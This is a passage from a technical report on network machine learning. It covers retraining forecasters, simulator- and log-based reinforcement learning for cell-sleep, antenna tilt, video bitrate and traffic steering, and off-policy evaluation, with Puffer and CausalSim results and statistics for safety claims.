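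The drift-triggered models needed 50 to 67 percent fewer retrainings. Their error was lower in seven series, the same in one and higher in eight, mostly by less than 4 percent. The exception was one server, whose memory forecasts were 19.2 percent worse. Its load changed suddenly and often, and after each alarm the detector stopped working while it collected data for a new reference period. The researchers suggest retraining on a schedule for series like this and when drift is detected for the rest. Even after an alarm, they waited until the end of the week to retrain, because a data scientist has to check the new model before it goes into service.

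*When to Retrain* (2026) reports a less favourable result for triggers. When every method had the same limited number of retrainings, a fixed schedule was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than an error-based trigger after sudden changes in artificial data, and 9.8 points more accurate during gradual ones. When changes kept recurring, the trigger did slightly better, but the difference may have been due to chance. Since neither approach was more accurate in every case, an operator could test both on its own data from the past year.

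*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) warns that frequent retraining without a real change in the data can fit the model to unstable features for a negligible gain. Sometimes engineers can correct a model's output instead of retraining it. In *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026) left a forecaster for Milan's mobile traffic unchanged and adjusted its output according to its recent errors. When they altered the data to imitate drift, the adjustment cut the average error by up to 30 percent. Engineers can alter data in the same way to test how any forecaster handles drift in the sandbox.

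#### Comparing the new version with the old

A retrained model is not necessarily better than its predecessor, so an operator has to test whether it is. In *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge*, Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that decides when to install new versions, but they assumed that each new version would be more accurate.

Engineers can compare a retrained model with the old version by running both on a frozen test set, which never changes and is never used for training. If the test set changed between versions, a higher score might only mean that the new examples were easier. The set should include storms, holidays and full stadiums, each scored separately, because a model can improve on average while forgetting how to handle one of these conditions. A frozen set becomes outdated, so both versions should also forecast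 the most recent weeks, which neither has trained on. The old version should stay available in case the new one fails in service.

### When a forecast drives an action

Testing a forecast for accuracy is not enough when a program acts on it, because the action can make a correct forecast wrong. For example, a coverage cell that would have been quiet fills up once the program puts the capacity cell to sleep. A similar problem can occur when many programs act on the same forecast. In simulations for *Predictive Traffic Shaping as a UE Network Control Loop in Wireless Systems* (2026), phones that all prepared for the same expected loss of signal only moved the burst of traffic earlier, unless a further rule spread it out.

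The most accurate forecast may also be the wrong one for the job. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues calculated an operating cost,

C = c_u U + c_o O

where U is the shortfall in capacity, O the excess, and c_u and c_o their prices. They made a shortfall nine times as expensive as an excess. The cheapest policy is then to provide the capacity that demand will stay below 90 percent of the time, since c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o) = 0.9. In week 6 the transformer followed this policy at a cost 36 percent lower than that of a conventional statistical forecast. But it never set a beam's capacity low enough to allow sleep, whereas the conventional forecast did so in 28.5 percent of hours. A forecaster tuned to avoid shortfalls could therefore make a cell-sleep program useless.

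These costs come from recorded demand, without applying the forecasts to a network. A closed-loop test applies them by running the forecaster and the control rule together in the sandbox, so each decision affects the measurements that the forecaster receives next. Demirci and colleagues ran one with a simulated satellite beam that served three areas in turn. They compared the most accurate forecaster on artificial traffic with the least accurate. The satellite lost about 2,500 bits per million with either forecaster when demand averaged 98 percent of capacity, and none when it averaged 90 percent or less.

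The planning interval mattered much more. With demand at 95 percent of capacity, planning every 60 seconds instead of every 1.5 seconds raised the loss from about 4 to 90 bits per million, even with the better forecaster. But the scheduler also considered how much data was already waiting, which probably compensated for many forecasting errors. An hourly cell-sleep program has fewer chances to correct itself, so a bad forecast may do more harm.

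For that program, engineers could run the closed loop four times on the same simulated traffic: with the existing fixed rule, with a forecast that repeats the last measurement, with the new forecaster, and with the true future demand in place of a forecast. If the run with true demand saves little more energy than the fixed rule, a better forecaster isn't worth building.

Closed-loop testing can also show that a model is useful when an accuracy test does not. The prediction error of Wu and colleagues' model was close to that of repeating the last measurement. But repeating the last measurement gives the same prediction whether a cell sleeps or stays on, so a controller can't use it to choose between the two. In closed-loop control, their model let cells sleep more than the two rival models they tested did, with about the same congestion.

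## Training reinforcement-learning controllers away from the live network

An RL controller learns from the results of its own actions, so it needs a closed loop during training as well as in the final test. A simulator or digital twin can provide one safely. Alternatively, the RL controller can learn from logs of what the existing controller did and what happened next.

Researchers have used both simulators and recorded network data to train controllers that set the tilt of base-station antennas. Tilting an antenna further down reduces interference with neighbouring cells but weakens coverage at the edge of its own. Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, first trained their agents in a simulator on a wide variety of scenarios. The agents then adjusted a test network in small steps, which limits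 the damage from any one bad decision. *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (2020) used data that operators already record. On data from a real 4G network, the learned policies outperformed the rule then in use.

*Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulators miss some of the complexity of real systems, so a policy trained in one may need major revisions once in service, which would harm users. *Enabling Online Reinforcement Learning Training for Open RAN* (2024) argues that an agent trained only on logs can't explore beyond what the operator has already recorded. It connects the ns-O-RAN simulator to Gymnasium, a Python library for building RL environments, so that agents can explore freely. Both criticisms are fair, and the choice between simulator and logs depends on how good the operator's simulator is and how varied its logs are.

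### Defining the task in a simulator

Engineers have to define the state, action, reward and episode before training starts. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (Demirel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these choices in detail for link adaptation, in which a base station chooses how densely to pack data into the radio signal before sending each packet. Denser packing carries more bits but fails more often. The usual rule raises an estimate of signal quality after a success and lowers it after a failure, with step sizes that keep the failure rate near a target, commonly 10 percent. The Ericsson researchers replaced this rule with an agent that picks one of 28 settings.

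**State.** The agent observes facts that rarely change, such as the cell's antenna type, bandwidth and transmit power, so one policy can serve very different cells. It also observes recent signal reports, recent transmission results and the amount of data waiting. Old measurements can mislead the agent, so the researchers replace signal reports with −1 once they pass a certain age. They encode each transmission result as 1 or −1, and this value moves towards 0 as the result ages.

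**Reward.** For attempt number n to deliver a packet, the agent receives

reward = S if the packet arrives, or −αn if it doesn't

where S is the number of bits delivered per unit of radio resource, counting the resources used in all attempts so far, and α sets the penalty for failure. S doesn't depend on the cell's bandwidth, which also helps one policy to serve many cells.

The researchers trained agents with three values of α. With α at 0, the agent packed data too densely and relied on retransmissions. It used radio resources efficiently, but more than 10 percent of transmissions failed, which reduced throughput. With α at 2, only a few percent failed, but the agent was so cautious that this also reduced throughput. A value of 0.5 gave the best throughput. Comparing the agents' rewards could not have shown this, because α affects how the reward is calculated.

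An **episode** is the stretch of experience over which the agent adds up its rewards. Here it is the lifetime of one packet, from the first attempt to delivery or the fifth failure. An episode must be long enough to include an action's consequences. If each episode of the cell-sleep agent lasted an hour, the agent would never learn that switching a cell off at 4 p.m. causes congestion at 5 p.m. Day-long episodes would include that congestion, and they could start and end at 4 a.m., when few consequences carry over.

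The level of detail the simulator needs also depends on the task. For controllers that act within milliseconds, Vilà and colleagues recommend modelling each user's channel, packet queue and retransmissions. Averages are often enough for slower controllers, though these may need a simulator that models how users move.

### Varying the simulated network

An agent that always trains in the same simulated network can learn that network's peculiarities. Domain randomization changes the simulator's parameters from one scenario to the next, so that the agent has to find a policy that works across all of them. Demirel and colleagues varied these parameters, among others:

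| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Cell radius | 166 to 1,200 metres |
| Bandwidth | 20 to 100 MHz |
| Transmit power | 20 to 100 watts |
| Users with bursty traffic | 5 to 100 |
| Users who download constantly | 1 to 10 |
| Speed of the constant downloaders | 0.67 to 30 metres per second |
| Share of users indoors | 20 to 80 percent |
| Type of phone receiver | Four types |

Combining 1,500 random sets of parameters with 160 random seeds gave 240,000 scenarios, which produced about 3 billion training examples. Forty copies of the agent collected these examples in parallel, each in 14 simulations at once. The share of actions chosen at random varied between copies, from almost none to 40 percent, a level no operator would accept on a live network.

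The resulting general policy raised throughput by about 10 percent over the usual rule when users downloaded constantly, and by over 20 percent when they moved at high speed. The researchers also trained a specialized policy on the same number of scenarios, all with constant downloads, and the general policy matched it in those conditions. The general policy's gain over the rule was about four times as large as the specialized policy's with bursty traffic, and about twice as large with mixed traffic. With a single user and no interference, where the usual rule is close to the best possible, the general policy still gained 2 to 5.5 percent. The specialized policy did worse than the rule near the base station because it failed to recognize an ideal signal.

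These results suggest that one policy could serve a whole network, which would save an operator from maintaining a separate model for each of thousands of cells. But the training and test scenarios came from the same simulator, and randomization prepares an agent only for differences in the parameters that engineers vary. An error in the simulator's formula for fading signals, for example, would affect all 240,000 scenarios.

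Demirel and colleagues name three further difficulties:

- The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their own list allows more than a million, of which they sampled 1,500.
- Some random combinations are physically impossible or absurd, such as hundreds of users in a 100-metre cell, and can mislead the agent. Engineers need to exclude them.
- Rewards that vary widely between scenarios can make training unstable.

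A controller that acts hourly also collects training examples slowly. A cell-sleep agent gets only 24 examples per cell from a simulated day, whereas link adaptation produces thousands per simulated second. This is another reason to train an hourly controller in a coarse, fast simulator.

### Choosing which scenarios to practise

Training on too wide a variety of conditions can also weaken a policy. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained agents to choose the quality of streamed video, set the speed at which a computer sends data, and distribute requests among servers. As the range of simulated conditions widened, the agents' advantage over traditional rules shrank rapidly. Each update of the policy typically used only 20 to 50 random environments, so with a wide range, successive updates could change the policy in conflicting ways.

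Curriculum learning addresses this by starting with easier scenarios and adding harder ones, but it is hard to know which scenarios will help. Choosing those in which the agent is furthest from the best possible result can fail. In one video-streaming example, more training on the set chosen this way barely improved the agent on that set and made it worse on another. Training on the other set improved both.

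Xia and colleagues' system, Genet, compares the agent with an existing rule instead:

Gap(p) = R_rule(p) − R_agent(p)

where p is a set of simulator parameters and R the average reward over ten environments with those parameters. If a simple rule does much better than the agent, there is clearly something for the agent to learn. If both do badly, the conditions may simply be hard. With its default settings, Genet works as follows:

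1. Train the agent for ten iterations on the current mix of scenarios.
2. Search for the parameters with the largest gap. The search tries 15 sets, using the results so far to decide which to try next.
3. Draw 30 percent of future scenarios from the parameters it found and 70 percent from the old mix, then return to step 1. Stop after changing the mix nine times.

Each round reduces the original range's share of the training scenarios, so the agent could forget what it learned there. After nine rounds, that share should be 0.7⁹, or 4 percent, although Xia and colleagues put it at about 10 percent. They found only mild forgetting, and reserving a minimum share for the original range made the results worse.

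Genet improved performance over ordinary RL training by 8 to 25 percent for video streaming, 14 to 24 percent for setting sending speed and 15 percent for distributing requests. It also concentrates training on the cases operators worry about most, where a new controller does worse than the one it replaces.

Genet would compare the cell-sleep agent with the existing threshold rule. It might find evenings when a football match fills a quiet suburb and the agent puts a cell to sleep that the rule leaves on. But Xia and colleagues acknowledge that Genet ignores conditions in which the rule performs poorly and the agent does no better. For example, the existing rule never puts a cell to sleep at noon. If the agent also learned to leave cells on at noon, the gap between their performance would be zero, and Genet would not look for the savings that the operator wants. Engineers should therefore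 add some daytime scenarios by hand or use a rule that also runs during the day.

### Training against the twin's worst error

Randomization trains the agent on many possible networks. If engineers know roughly how wrong their digital twin can be, they can also train the agent to cope with the worst error within that limit. Yu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) did this for antenna tilt in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks*. Their agent chooses tilts based on users' positions, which have a small random error in the twin.

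A slightly different position would lead the policy to favour a slightly different tilt. When an action turns out better than expected, the training method assumes the position error that would have made the policy least likely to choose it. When an action turns out worse than expected, the method assumes the error that would have made it most likely. Training then minimizes

L = (1 − κ) L_ordinary + κ L_worst

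where L_ordinary is the usual training loss, L_worst is the loss under these pessimistic assumptions, and κ is the weight given to them. This favours policies that still choose well when the positions are slightly wrong.

The agent earned 38.5 percent more reward than one trained without the pessimistic term using PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. It could also learn more from the twin's inaccurate data. A second agent decided how much training data to collect from the physical network, and the collection delay fell by up to 28 percent.

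The experiment had only ten users and three cells, and its "physical" network was also simulated. The method needs a limit on the error, which engineers may not know, and it doesn't help with mechanisms the twin omits. An operator that wants no exploration on its live network should also leave out the second agent, because collecting data there means trying tilts on real users.

### Learning from the existing controller's logs

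An agent can avoid the simulator's errors by learning from logs of the live network. Each entry records a state s, the action a that the existing controller took, the reward r and the next state s′. Many methods use these entries to train a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. For each entry, they move Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

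where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

The maximum is unreliable because it includes actions that the existing controller never took in that state. The estimates for those actions are guesses, and the formula uses the highest estimate even when it is one of these guesses.

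Suppose that in the next state, a half-busy cell at 2 p.m., leaving the cell on is worth 10 and putting it to sleep is worth 8. The logs contain many examples of leaving it on, so that estimate is correct. They contain no examples of sleep, so that estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, at 13 or 3. The maximum of the two estimates is then 13 or 10, which averages 11.5, although the best action is worth only 10. Taking the maximum therefore overestimates the value of the state on average, even though the errors in the sleep estimate average to zero.

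This overestimate enters the targets for earlier hours and spreads from there. The finished policy also prefers the overrated action and puts the cell to sleep half the time. Because the agent learns from logs, it can't correct the estimate by trying sleep and seeing that it is worse, as it would in a simulator.

#### Penalizing or avoiding unfamiliar actions

One remedy, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the training loss:

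penalty = w × (average Q of the actions the new policy would choose − average Q of the logged actions)

Training reduces the penalty by lowering the estimates for actions that the new policy favours and raising those for actions in the logs. In the example, this would lower the 13 and raise the 10 until sleep no longer looked better. If the weight w is too high, the agent just copies the existing controller, and if it is too low, the agent overestimates its favoured actions again.

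Another remedy keeps the policy itself close to the logs. Advantage-weighted actor-critic, or AWAC, trains the policy to imitate logged actions but gives each one the weight

exp(A ÷ λ)

where A is how much better the action was than the policy's usual result in that state. With λ at 1, an action that was better by 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one that was worse by 1 gets 0.37. The policy mostly imitates the existing controller's better decisions, so it seldom chooses an action missing from the logs. A higher λ brings it closer to plain imitation.

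*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a more cautious method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, to antenna tilt. Where the data contain too few examples of an action, the new policy follows the existing controller.

### Video calls: making the right decisions sooner

Agarwal and colleagues' system, Mowgli, uses conservative Q-learning to set the bitrate of video calls. Many calls use Google Congestion Control (GCC), a set of hand-written rules that adjusts the bitrate as conditions change. GCC tends to make the right adjustment too late. In two of the researchers' examples, it took 3 seconds to respond fully to a drop in the network's capacity and 40 seconds to respond to a rise.

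The logs therefore contain good decisions made at the wrong times. Before training a controller, the researchers calculated how well one could do if it knew the network's true capacity but used only bitrates that GCC had chosen in the same call. Such a controller would have raised the average bitrate by 19 percent and cut freezes by 80 percent. An operator could make a similar calculation in a simulator before starting this kind of training, since a small gain would mean that a controller could learn little from the logs.

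On emulated networks, Mowgli achieved an average bitrate 15 to 39 percent higher than GCC's and reduced freezes by 60 to 100 percent. In tests on real mobile networks in four US cities, its bitrate was 17.7 percent higher than GCC's on the more variable networks, with about as many freezes. Without the penalty for unfamiliar actions, the freeze rate at the 90th percentile rose more than twelvefold.

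The logs were also noisy, because the same bitrate in the same state could work well once and badly the next time. Mowgli handles this by predicting a range of possible outcomes instead of an average. Without this feature, the 90th-percentile freeze rate rose more than tenfold.

The researchers also trained an agent by trial and error during calls on their testbed. The finished agent performed about as well as Mowgli or somewhat better. During its training, however, 62 percent of calls had a lower bitrate than with GCC and 43 percent froze more, even though the system switched back to GCC when it detected trouble.

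An important gap in Mowgli's evidence is that its logs came from running GCC on emulated networks, because the researchers had no access to a commercial service. Logs from real calls would probably be messier.

### Traffic steering on a US operator's network

*Cascade Reinforcement Learning with State Space Factorization for O-RAN-based Traffic Steering* (Sun, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CaRL, an agent that adjusts six settings controlling when phones move from one cell to another. It observes the time, the weekday, and the frequency, load and throughput of both cells, and its reward is the average download throughput. The researchers trained it with an improved version of AWAC on logs from a cautious rule that a large US mobile operator had run on its network.

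CaRL divides the work among several small policies, each for a different kind of traffic, and blends their outputs. For a new area, it adds a policy by averaging the parameters of the existing ones, giving more weight to those that suit the new traffic. In a digital twin of two US cities, CaRL raised throughput over the operator's usual settings by 24 percent in the city that supplied the logs and by 18 percent in the other.

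The researchers then tried the agent on the live network in two areas of the north-eastern United States, each with three base stations. Throughput was about 18.5 percent higher than in a week with the usual settings. Handovers, in which a phone switches cells, rose by about 57 percent. The reward didn't count handovers, so training didn't teach the agent to limit them. Each handover can interrupt service briefly, but only about 0.02 percent ended in a dropped connection. Sun and colleagues considered the increase acceptable.

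This is rare evidence from paying customers' phones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from logs, because the agent kept learning during the trial. The trial also compared different weeks, although total traffic was similar in both.

### Choosing between the two

| | Simulator or digital twin | Logs of the existing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The network's layout, its traffic, and measurements to calibrate the simulator | States, actions and results, with different actions in similar conditions |
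| Exploration possible | Any action that the simulator can represent | None; the agent can only reuse recorded actions at other times |
| Typical failure | The agent exploits an error in the simulator | The agent overrates an action that the logs lack |
| Sign of the failure | The reward collapses in a second simulator or after a small change of parameters | Predicted rewards exceed anything in the logs, or the agent often picks actions that the old controller never took in similar conditions |

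GCC's logs suit offline training because its bitrate changes constantly. But the logs of the existing cell-sleep rule contain no examples of sleep at 2 p.m. No penalty or weighting can supply them, and a cautious method would learn to leave the cell on. The cell-sleep agent should train in a simulator, with the logs used to set the traffic and check the results. Learning from logs would be more promising if the operator had used different thresholds at otherwise similar sites.

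Engineers can also record logs in a sandbox, as the ColO-RAN researchers did in their emulator. There they can try actions that the live controller never takes, but an agent trained on these logs inherits any errors in the sandbox.

### Watching the policy after training

Neither kind of training covers every condition the agent will meet. The framework from Vilà and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya therefore connects training with monitoring in service. Engineers specify which features of the live network the training environment must reproduce and which conditions the agent should practise. The environment can be a simulator, which may be kept up to date as a digital twin, or a trial network with test traffic. After training and passing a test there, the agent goes into service, where it explores little or not at all. A monitoring program tracks the agent's KPIs and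 compares live conditions with those in the training data.

In one demonstration, two companies shared five cells, and each had an agent that could raise, lower or keep its share of each cell's capacity. The agents trained for 2 million steps on traffic spread evenly across the cells. In a simulated live network with similar traffic, they met about 96 percent of the demand covered by the companies' service agreements. When crowds made the traffic uneven, that figure fell by around 25 percent, but the share of assigned capacity in use stayed high, so an operator watching only capacity use would have missed the problem.

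The monitoring program also measured how far the current load in each cell was from the closest example in the training data. This distance averaged about 0.08 while traffic was even, then rose abruptly before service deteriorated, so it can give an early warning. It also helps identify the cause. If service gets worse while the distance is large, the agent probably needs training on the new conditions. If the distance is small, the agent has already been trained on similar traffic, so engineers should look for a fault or an error in the simulator before retraining it.

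Service may get worse during retraining, so Vilà and colleagues keep a backup ready, which can be another trained policy or a controller that doesn't use machine learning.

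## Judging whether sandbox results will hold on the live network

A controller can do well in every sandbox test and still serve real users no better than a much simpler rule. The strongest evidence comes from Puffer, a free public website where Stanford researchers stream live television to compare programs that choose the video quality.

### Simulator-trained controllers on Puffer

Puffer cuts each channel into chunks of about two seconds and encodes every chunk in ten versions, from small and blurred to large and sharp. A controller picks which version of each chunk to send. If it picks one too large for the viewer's connection, the buffer (the video waiting in the player) runs out and playback stalls.

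In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) assigned every viewing session to a controller at random, without telling viewers which one. In about a year, the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison covered eight months of 2019 and included five controllers, 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

Pensieve is an RL agent trained in a simulator on recorded connection speeds. BBA, the simplest of the five, bases its choices on how full the buffer is. Two versions of model predictive control (MPC) plan several chunks ahead, using a forecast based on the last five measured speeds. Fugu plans the same way, but its forecast comes from a neural network trained on Puffer's own data by supervised learning.

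| Controller | Source of training data | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Live network | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | None | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Robust MPC | None | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve had worse picture quality than BBA. Its small advantage in stalls may be due to chance, since the margin of error on each stall figure was between 13 and 21 percent. Yet in the paper that introduced it, Pensieve had beaten BBA and both versions of MPC. Only Fugu did better than BBA on both picture quality and stalls.

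Pensieve did poorly partly for reasons unrelated to simulators. Its reward counts bitrate, and it came second of the five algorithms in bitrate, but Yan and colleagues judged picture quality. Its training data also came from other networks. When the researchers retrained it on speeds recorded at Puffer, it improved but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

A cleaner comparison is between two copies of Fugu that had the same design and learning method and differed only in the source of their training data. The researchers trained the second copy on data from an emulator and ran both on the site. The emulator-trained copy did far worse than every other controller, a result the researchers called "horrible".

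Yan and colleagues suspect that recorded speeds leave out too much, such as changing delays and competing traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (2025) criticizes simulators and emulators for video calls on the same grounds, and adds that they miss the variety of users' devices. Fugu's forecaster avoids the problem because it needs only records of how long each chunk took to arrive.

### Later results, on Puffer and elsewhere

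Simulator-trained RL has since done much better on the same site. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that fewer than 6.5 percent of Puffer's recorded connections were slower than the average bitrate of the best-quality video. An agent trained on randomly chosen recordings therefore gets little practice with difficult ones. The researchers grouped the recordings by features such as average speed and variability, then drew equally from each group.

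Their controller, Gelato, ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of viewing. It stalled 78 percent less than Fugu and 81 percent less than BBA, with better picture quality than either. A version trained on randomly chosen recordings stalled 45 percent less than a carefully tuned conventional controller, while the rebalanced version stalled 75 percent less. So the 2019 trial does not show that simulator training is hopeless. Gelato trained on recordings from the target network, with a reward that matched what the researchers measured, and this probably explains much of the difference from the 2019 result.

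That success did not carry over well to other settings, however. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, put streaming servers in São Paulo, Zurich, Mumbai and Ohio and paid 11,156 people to watch. They tested Maguro and Unagi, two simulator-trained RL controllers that lead on Puffer. Maguro appears to be Gelato under another name. Both RL controllers stalled almost four times as much as Fugu, while plain BBA stalled about as little as Fugu. In São Paulo, both RL controllers stalled for more than 3 percent of the time.

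The sessions averaged under three minutes, and only 20 of the 510 hours came from Mumbai, so the exact ratios could change with more data. Hoffman and colleagues also question whether Puffer's audience is representative. An unchanged version of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019, which they attribute to viewers with bad connections giving up on the site. Faster home broadband might also explain some of the drop.

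A mobile operator is in a better position than a company that streams to the whole world, because it has one network and can train on that network's records. But if a vendor offers a controller that got excellent results in another country, those results may not hold on the operator's own network.

### Why replaying recorded traffic misleads

The usual way to test a video controller is to replay recorded connection speeds and calculate what the new controller would have done with them. But the speed of a download depends on the chunk size the controller chooses, because a sender takes time to reach the connection's full speed and a small chunk may finish downloading before then. Replay ignores this and uses the same speeds whatever the controller chooses.

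Suppose a connection can carry 8 Mbit/s, but each download transfers nothing for the first half second. A cautious controller requests a chunk of 4 Mbit. It takes one second, so the log records a speed of 4 Mbit/s. A bolder controller would have requested 12 Mbit, which would have taken two seconds. The replay divides 12 Mbit by the recorded speed and predicts three seconds. If the buffer held 2.5 seconds of video, the replay shows the bolder controller causing a stall that would never have happened.

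Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues (2017) warned in *Biases in Data-Driven Networking, and What to Do About Them* that such skews can lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. The equivalent mistake for the cell-sleep program is to replay each cell's recorded traffic separately, so that switching off the capacity cell adds nothing to the coverage cell's load. Replaying the whole sector's demand is better but still imperfect, because the record of a congested hour shows the traffic the network delivered, not what users wanted.

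### Correcting the recording

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of the controller's choice from the condition of the connection. It depends on a randomized trial like Puffer's, in which chance decides which controller each viewer gets. Each controller is therefore used on the same mix of good and bad connections, so any difference in average speed must come from the controllers' choices.

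In the simplest case, the recorded speed is the product of two numbers, one for the choice and one for the hidden condition of the connection. If sessions with small chunks average 4 Mbit/s and sessions with large chunks average 6, choosing large chunks multiplies the speed by 1.5. A session that recorded 3 Mbit/s with small chunks would then have reached 4.5 with large ones.

Real connections are more complicated than this, so CausalSim replaces the multiplication with three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden condition from the choice and the recorded speed. The second uses that estimate to predict which controller was in use. If its predictions are better than chance, the estimate still contains traces of the controller's choices, so training adjusts the first network until the predictions are no better than chance. The third network uses the resulting estimate to predict what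 would have followed a different choice.

The researchers tested this on more than 230,000 Puffer sessions. They hid all the data from one controller, predicted its results from the other controllers' sessions, and compared the predictions with the actual results. CausalSim's predictions of time stalled were wrong by 2 to 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for ordinary replay and 29 to 187 percent for a neural network trained in the standard way. When ordinary replay simulated BBA on sessions recorded with a controller called BOLA2, the predicted buffer levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's.

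Alomar and colleagues then used CausalSim to choose a controller and tested their choice on live users. BOLA is a conventional controller widely used in industry, and Marx, Yan and Winstein (2020), in *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer*, had reported that two versions of it gave better picture quality than BBA but stalled more. In two days of simulation, Alomar and colleagues tried more than 150 variants of BOLA and BBA and picked a BOLA variant. Ordinary replay predicted that this variant would stall 34 percent more than BBA, while CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58 percent more than the variant. In the live test on Puffer, BBA stalled 43 percent more than the variant.

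CausalSim ranked the two original BOLA versions in the wrong order, so it can't be relied on to rank controllers that perform almost equally. It also requires that the controller's choices don't affect the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues say it would fail if the controller changed the route, for example, because a different route has different conditions.

An operator could collect suitable data for the cell-sleep program by randomly assigning different sleep thresholds to similar sites. The hidden condition would be users' demand, which probably doesn't change much when a cell sleeps unless the congestion makes people give up. But if the displaced phones move to a neighbouring site, they change conditions there, so the engineers would have to model neighbouring sites as a group.

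### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

Sometimes an operator only wants to know how well a new policy would do on average. Logs can answer that without a simulator, provided that the old policy had an element of chance. The estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where n is the number of logged decisions, rᵢ the reward that followed decision i, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) the probability that a policy takes the logged action aᵢ in state sᵢ. If the new policy would take an action twice as often as the old one did, each logged example of that action counts double. This is called importance weighting, or inverse propensity scoring.

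Suppose that in quiet afternoon hours, the old policy left a capacity cell on with probability 0.8 and put it to sleep with probability 0.2. The new policy would choose each with probability 0.5. The weights are then 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for "on" and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for "sleep".

| Decision | Logged action | Reward | Weight | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 4 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 2 | On | 6 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
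| 3 | Sleep | 9 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | On | 4 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 5 | On | 6 | 0.625 | 3.75 |

The last column adds up to 35, so the new policy's estimated value is 7 per decision. That looks better than the old policy's average of 5.8, but almost two thirds of the total comes from decision 3. If that hour had ended in congestion and a reward of −1, the estimate would have been 2. Five decisions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the shortage of data is worst for actions the old policy rarely took.

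#### Actions that the old policy never took

Now suppose the old policy always left the cell on in the afternoon, as Ericsson's baseline rule did. The weight for "on" becomes 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5, and the log contains no examples of sleep. With five "on" decisions that average 5, the estimate is 2.5. That figure is meaningless because it counts the missing half of the new policy's decisions as zero. If the new policy always chose sleep, every weight would be zero and so would the estimate, however well or badly sleep performed.

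One useful check is whether the weights average close to 1. Here they average 0.5, a sign that half of what the new policy does is missing from the log.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combines the weights with a model that predicts the reward of each action. The estimate starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the weighted log. It is right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are accurate, and Bartulovic and colleagues recommend it for networks. It does not solve the afternoon case, because the log contains no sleep decisions that could correct the model's prediction for sleep.

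Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend evaluation from logs to some policies that involve no chance, such as fixed thresholds. A cell at 9.9 percent utilization and one at 10.1 percent are almost identical, yet at 3 a.m. the rule puts only the first to sleep. Comparing many such pairs would show the effect of sleep near the threshold at night, but would reveal little about its effect on a cell at 20 percent in the afternoon.

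#### Long sequences of decisions

The formula also works only if decisions don't affect later hours. If they do, the engineers have to weight whole sequences of decisions, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its decisions.

Even if the old policy had an 80 percent chance each hour of choosing what the new one would choose, the chance that it did so for all 24 hours of a day is 0.8²⁴, or about 1 in 212. Only about five of 1,000 logged days would count, each with a weight of 212. For an xApp that acts once a second, with the same 80 percent chance each time, about one minute in 650,000 would match throughout.

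*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the combined method to sequences of decisions, and a good model makes the estimate less erratic. But the more the estimate depends on the model, the more it resembles a simulation, which also needs evidence that its model is right. The cell-sleep agent makes long sequences of decisions that the old rule never made, so logs alone are not enough to determine whether its policy is safe.

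### How many clean runs a safety claim needs

Engineers who turn to the simulator instead might report that the controller completed 1,000 test runs without a failure. What does that establish? If the true probability of failure in a run is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

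The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, but not lower rates.

The controller needs about 30,000 runs with no failures to support a target of one failure in 10,000 runs. If each run simulates a day in one sector, those runs cover 82 years of operation, so the simulator has to run much faster than real time.

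A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and two raise it to about 63,000. The engineers should decide how many runs to do and how many failures to accept before they start. If they add runs after each failure until the figures look good, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 may also be high for a large network. On a network with 64,000 sites, about the size of Rakuten Mobile's, one failure per 10,000 site-days would mean about six failures a day.

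The bound applies only if the live network has a similar mix of conditions to the test. If a football match fills the sector on one day in 1,000, 30,000 random days include about 30 match days. If the controller fails on none of them, the test shows only that it fails on fewer than 10 percent of match days, so rare conditions need separate test runs.

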